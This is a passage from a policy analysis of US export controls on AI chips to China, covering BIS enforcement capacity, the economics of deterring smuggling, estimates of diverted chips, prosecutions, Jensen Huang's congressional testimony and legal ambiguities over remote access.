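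A known exemption for old contracts would also give buyers a reason to sign as many as possible before a ban. The Information reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, when many expected new restrictions. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban came. If BIS had spared existing orders, China might have received several times as many.

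Australia reduced this problem by setting its cutoff on the day it announced the scheme and by denying protection to later extensions. BIS could do the same, but that cutoff doesn't help if buyers have already guessed what is coming. BIS could instead protect only small orders, or only those due within a few weeks.

The government could also protect the seller from losses while still blocking delivery, as it did for grain traders in 1980. If it had bought Nvidia's stranded H20s, it could have covered most of the $4.5 billion loss and resold some of the chips outside China. That would weaken one of the seller's main reasons to fight a control. But it would be hard to justify to taxpayers for a company as profitable as Nvidia, and the Chinese buyer would still have a reason to switch to Huawei.

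Some chip rules do resemble fuel restrictions. The January 2026 rule protects supply at home by giving American buyers priority, so exempting old contracts from that priority would do about as much harm as it does for gas, by delaying American buyers. A contract with a buyer in China would still be a poor candidate for exemption, because the United States also wants to limit what China gets.

Contract protection makes more sense for data centers in friendly countries. A Malaysian developer serving a Japanese carmaker poses little risk by itself, and the United States wants such companies to keep choosing American chips. BIS could let these developers receive chips they ordered before a new rule if they accepted checks against diversion. They would still have the same problem as the Korean investor in Queensland, because a data center takes many years to pay for itself and will need new chips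 after the protected order has arrived.

Mutual dependence probably gives a buyer more security than a contract does. Australia's best protection was its gas, which Asian refining countries needed as much as Australia needed their fuel. China has similar leverage through rare earths, and the Netherlands through ASML's machines. For a country with nothing comparable, American chip companies may be the most useful allies, because they also lose sales when exports are restricted.

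## Enforcing controls that keep changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves much of the enforcement of chip controls to chip sellers, who decide whether a sale needs a license, identify the buyer and keep the records. BIS staff can inspect only a tiny fraction of shipments. Frequent rule changes make enforcement harder, because sellers have to work out which rule applies and smugglers can hope that a rule won't last.

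### What a seller has to know

Export licenses usually come with conditions. For example, the buyer may have to promise not to resell the chips, or the seller may have to report where they end up. A company that breaks a condition has broken the law even though BIS approved the sale.

Many chip sales outside China need no license unless the buyer is Chinese-owned or plans a forbidden use, so enforcement depends heavily on what the seller knows. US export rules define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a "high probability" that a fact is true as well as practical certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards what they have seen or deliberately avoids finding out.

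BIS tells exporters to look for warning signs, which it calls red flags. One would be a new company with no history in computing that orders thousands of chips. A seller that finds a red flag must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or drop the sale. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says.

BIS can fine a company that ships a controlled chip to China without a license even if the company thought it didn't need one. But some requirements, including the customer-based one in the November 2026 rule on remote access, apply only if the exporter knows how the chips will be used. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted "willfully," which generally means knowing the conduct was illegal.

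### BIS's staff and inspections

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials stationed abroad, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas the year before. The unit covers every controlled product and country, so only some of its staff work on AI chips.

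The administration asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $235 million to $450 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would get $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The House Appropriations Committee supported an increase in its version of the spending bill, as its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* shows.

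Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). They might, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than two and a half times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. But a few large companies can account for most of a year's total, and fines are a poor measure of success because BIS would collect less if enforcement prevented most violations.

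BIS officers also visit buyers, before a sale to check that they are genuine or afterward to confirm that they still have the goods. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for visits after delivery in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, out of 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody had reason to divert.

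The follow-up was more worrying. Of the 642 checks, 99 remained open for months or years, and officers never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff did not put the Chinese companies on BIS's watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), from the same office, found weaknesses in how BIS chose and followed up checks on goods that might reach Russia.

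BIS made 238 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2023, up from 62 in 2022. In October 2022, BIS had warned that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments kept blocking its inspectors. The threat probably helped, although China also lifted its Covid restrictions that winter.

### When a violation pays

For someone who cares only about money, breaking an export control pays when

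G > p × F

G is the profit from the violation, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and F is the penalty. The largest civil fine is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 restricted chips for $30,000 each and sells them in China. The table shows how high the chance of a maximum civil fine must be for the sale to lose money on average, ignoring prison and any additional costs.

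| Situation | Price in China | Profit | Maximum fine | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that buyers expect to last | $45,000 | $15 million | $90 million | 17% |
| A ban that buyers expect to end soon | $36,000 | $6 million | $72 million | 8% |
| A ban that the government has just tightened | $55,000 | $25 million | $110 million | 23% |

When buyers expect controls to be relaxed, the gain from smuggling (G) falls because they can wait for legal chips. But smugglers may also expect a lower chance of a fine (p) and a smaller fine (F) if they think officials will lose interest in a rule they are about to drop. In the example, smuggling falls only if the chance of a fine stays above 8%.

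Tightening controls makes chips scarcer, which raises the gain from smuggling (G). It raises the chance of being caught (p) only if BIS gets more agents or better information, because otherwise the same staff have more rules to enforce. Penalties may also rise, but they do little to deter a trader who doesn't expect to be caught.

A grace period keeps some shipments legal until a deadline, so they carry no risk of a penalty. Buyers therefore rush to take delivery, and investigators later have to work out which shipments were on their way in time. Shorter grace periods reduce both problems but give honest companies less time to adjust.

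Actual profits may be larger than in the example. If a smuggler could buy an eight-chip H200 server for $300,000 and sell it at the October 2026 price of about $900,000, the profit would be $600,000. The maximum fine would be $1.8 million, so the chance of a fine would have to exceed 33% for the expected fine to be larger than the profit.

Fines can deter large companies. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to China's SMIC without licenses. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the roughly $126 million in sales. If Applied Materials earned a gross profit of about half the sales, or $63 million, the sales would have been worth the risk only if the chance of being fined was below 25%. A small trading company may be unable to pay such a fine, so the threat of prison matters more to the people who run it.

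Kessler told Congress that penalties had risen more than 18-fold between 2024 and 2025. The increase looks large because BIS imposed only $16 million in penalties in 2024. In 2023, it had fined one company, the disk-drive maker Seagate, $300 million for sales to Huawei.

### How many chips have reached China

Nanos and colleagues report a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts and a B300 about 2, including servers and cooling. The estimate implies between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips, eight to eleven times the number of H200s Nvidia appears to have sold to China under license.

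The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China. It has found a shortfall for years and treats most of the missing chips as diverted. It also cites the gap between Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics. The public trade data for 2026 imply roughly 220,000 chips, which would use 300 to 440 megawatts. That is less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends largely on private data that the firm sells to subscribers.

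Some of the mismatch has innocent explanations. For example, the two governments record shipments differently, and the customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade statistics never match exactly, and that American and Taiwanese figures differ too. The average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026, which the firm takes as a sign of AI chips. Memory prices were also rising steeply then, which could explain part of the increase, but hardly an average of $400,000.

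Missing chips may also be in warehouses or in data centers that SemiAnalysis has not found. A restricted chip in China was not necessarily smuggled, since Nvidia legally sold A800s, H800s and H20s there before BIS restricted them.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This can't be compared directly with SemiAnalysis's figure, which is a total rather than a yearly number. Together with the criminal cases, the estimates make it hard to doubt that diversion has been large, but 1.5 gigawatts is one firm's estimate and could be well off.

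### Prosecutions

The Justice Department has brought several criminal cases over AI chips. The table gives the position when it announced each one.

| Announced | Place | Goods | Charges or pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s | Two people charged |
| November 2025 | Florida | 400 A100s exported, and attempts to export H100s and H200s | Four people charged |
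| December 2025 | Texas | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A company and its owner pleaded guilty, and two other people faced charges |
| March 2026 | New York | About $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia | Three people charged |

The New York case is by far the largest. Kessler described it as a scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. The charges are allegations, and the $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought, not only what prosecutors say went to China.

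Cases against large companies usually end in settlements. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and pay more than $140 million, including a $95 million penalty from BIS. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million in penalties in a case involving a company on the Entity List.

The four chip cases in the table total roughly $2.7 billion, or about 54,000 chips at $50,000 each. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, prosecutors have charged people over at most 5% to 7% of the diverted chips. That is well below the chance of being caught needed to deter smugglers in the examples above, although the comparison leaves out prison, seized goods and investigations that are still secret.

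Staff shortages may not be the only reason for the low number. Some former officials accuse the Commerce Department under Lutnick of failing to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

### What Jensen Huang said about smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the newest systems were too large and heavy to smuggle easily. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) recounts that he had often sounded equally certain.

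Huang was much less certain when two House committees questioned him under oath for about 12 hours on December 1, 2026. *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (PBS News, 2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. He said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had happened. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) relays that account from Bloomberg, but its headline goes too far, because accepting that others diverted Nvidia's chips is different from admitting that Nvidia sold them illegally.

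Huang denied that in his written statement. He said it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026). He also said that to his knowledge Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, had not diverted any to China. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), Huang also believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them.

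That last assurance is narrower than the legal test. A seller can have "knowledge" if it saw a high probability of diversion and chose not to look further, even if it didn't believe the customer was a smuggler. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Huang's answers were truthful, they showed "willful blindness." But even if Huang didn't know, an investigation would have to establish what Nvidia's sales and compliance staff knew. At the Senate hearing two days later, Senator Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents, as Hendrix shows.

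### A year of doubt about an old requirement

Sellers have to know both the rules and their customers, and BIS sometimes left the rules unclear. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it didn't say whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China still applied.

Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company ordered H100s in June 2025. The regulations required a license, but the requirement was now part of a rule BIS had promised not to enforce. A cautious seller would have applied for a license anyway, while a less cautious one could have shipped the chips and pointed to BIS's announcement.

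BIS settled the question 383 days after that announcement, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The bureau said that the 2023 requirement still applied and that its promise had never covered sales to Chinese-owned companies. It also referred exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

The guidance left some doubt about chips already in use. BIS told "bona fide" data center operators who were otherwise following the rules that they could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice." Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when further notice might come.

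This kind of uncertainty helps people who break the rules deliberately as well as those who make honest mistakes. A defendant who shipped chips during those 383 days could argue that the law was unclear, which would make it harder to prove that they acted willfully. The argument would be much weaker if the defendant had also lied about the buyer, since people have little reason to hide a sale they believe is legal.

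BIS has also given companies less help in understanding the rules. Official training and outreach slowed while penalties rose, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Large chip companies can hire lawyers to interpret the rules, but a small server reseller may guess at what they require.

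### Were earlier data centers legal?

The remote access rule of November 2026 contains assertions about existing data centers that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, and these reopened the question of what companies had been allowed to do before the rule. If those data centers broke the law, their suppliers could face penalties for past sales.

BIS said in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing time was not an export, and this gives industry a strong argument. The law firm Wiley therefore concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before November 2026. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, so Congress seems to have thought existing controls did not cover it. Operators can also cite BIS's assurance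 in May 2026 that they need not shut down.

The government's best argument is that those opinions covered the service, not the sale of the chips. Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to send chips to a Malaysian company if they knew that a Chinese company was the real buyer, however the two companies described their arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned in May 2025 that selling chips to a foreign cloud company could require a license if the exporter knew the chips would be used, on behalf of Chinese companies, to train models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. When BIS announced the November rule, it said the aim was to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions," which fits the view that some earlier arrangements were already illegal.

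Each argument can be right about some data centers. An operator that bought chips for itself and rented some of them to a Chinese customer was probably acting legally. The case for legality is much weaker if the operator bought the chips with a Chinese company's money, for that company's sole use and under its control. Most disputes will probably depend on contracts and messages that only the companies have.

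The dispute could also discourage compliance with the new rule. To apply for a license before the February 2027 deadline, the operator of an existing data center has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and BIS might use that information to investigate how the operator got its chips. Some operators may quietly stop renting to those customers instead of applying. BIS could reduce this problem by promising not to penalize applicants for past rentals, but companies have seen such promises leave important questions unanswered.

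### Legal sales and smuggling cases

The Justice Department announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025. The US attorney there warned, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology." The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to China.

The change in policy gives smugglers little legal protection. Courts generally judge conduct by the rules in force when it occurred. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue sellers for breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked. BIS has kept the license requirement for the H200, so selling one to China without a license is still illegal.

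The President's decision to allow licensed sales may help defendants in other ways. Jurors may wonder why someone should go to prison for selling a chip that Nvidia can now sell to the same country. Federal sentencing guidelines also let judges consider how much a violation threatened national security, and a defendant can argue that the decision shows the threat was small. Prosecutors can reply that the licensed sales came with laboratory tests, limits on volume and checks on users, none of which applied to smuggled chips.

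Licensed sales also make investigations harder. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence that someone had broken the law. Now that Nvidia has sold tens of thousands of them legally, investigators have to match individual chips to licenses. A Blackwell chip in China is still strong evidence of a violation, because the US government has not approved Blackwell sales there.

The H200's price in mainland China tripled while BIS was approving licenses. A legal supply should reduce smuggling by lowering the price that smugglers can charge, but Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out. The policy therefore gave defendants a new argument but left most of the profit in smuggling.

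### Help from host governments

BIS can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore without the local government's consent. Local police and customs officers can search it, but their governments have to decide whether an American rule is worth enforcing. Those governments have less reason to train inspectors and build tracking systems for a rule that Washington may soon drop.

Malaysia introduced a re-export permit in July 2025 and still became subject to the license requirement of November 2026, so other governments could conclude that cooperating brings little benefit. But Malaysia promptly promised to review past shipments, which suggests that the threat of losing chips still works, at least for measures a government can announce quickly.

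Singapore has relied on its own criminal law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Officials said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Lying to a supplier would still be illegal in Singapore if the United States repealed its export rule, so this approach is probably easier for a host government to sustain, but it covers only deals in which someone lied. If the supplier knew where the chips were going, the sale would break only American law.
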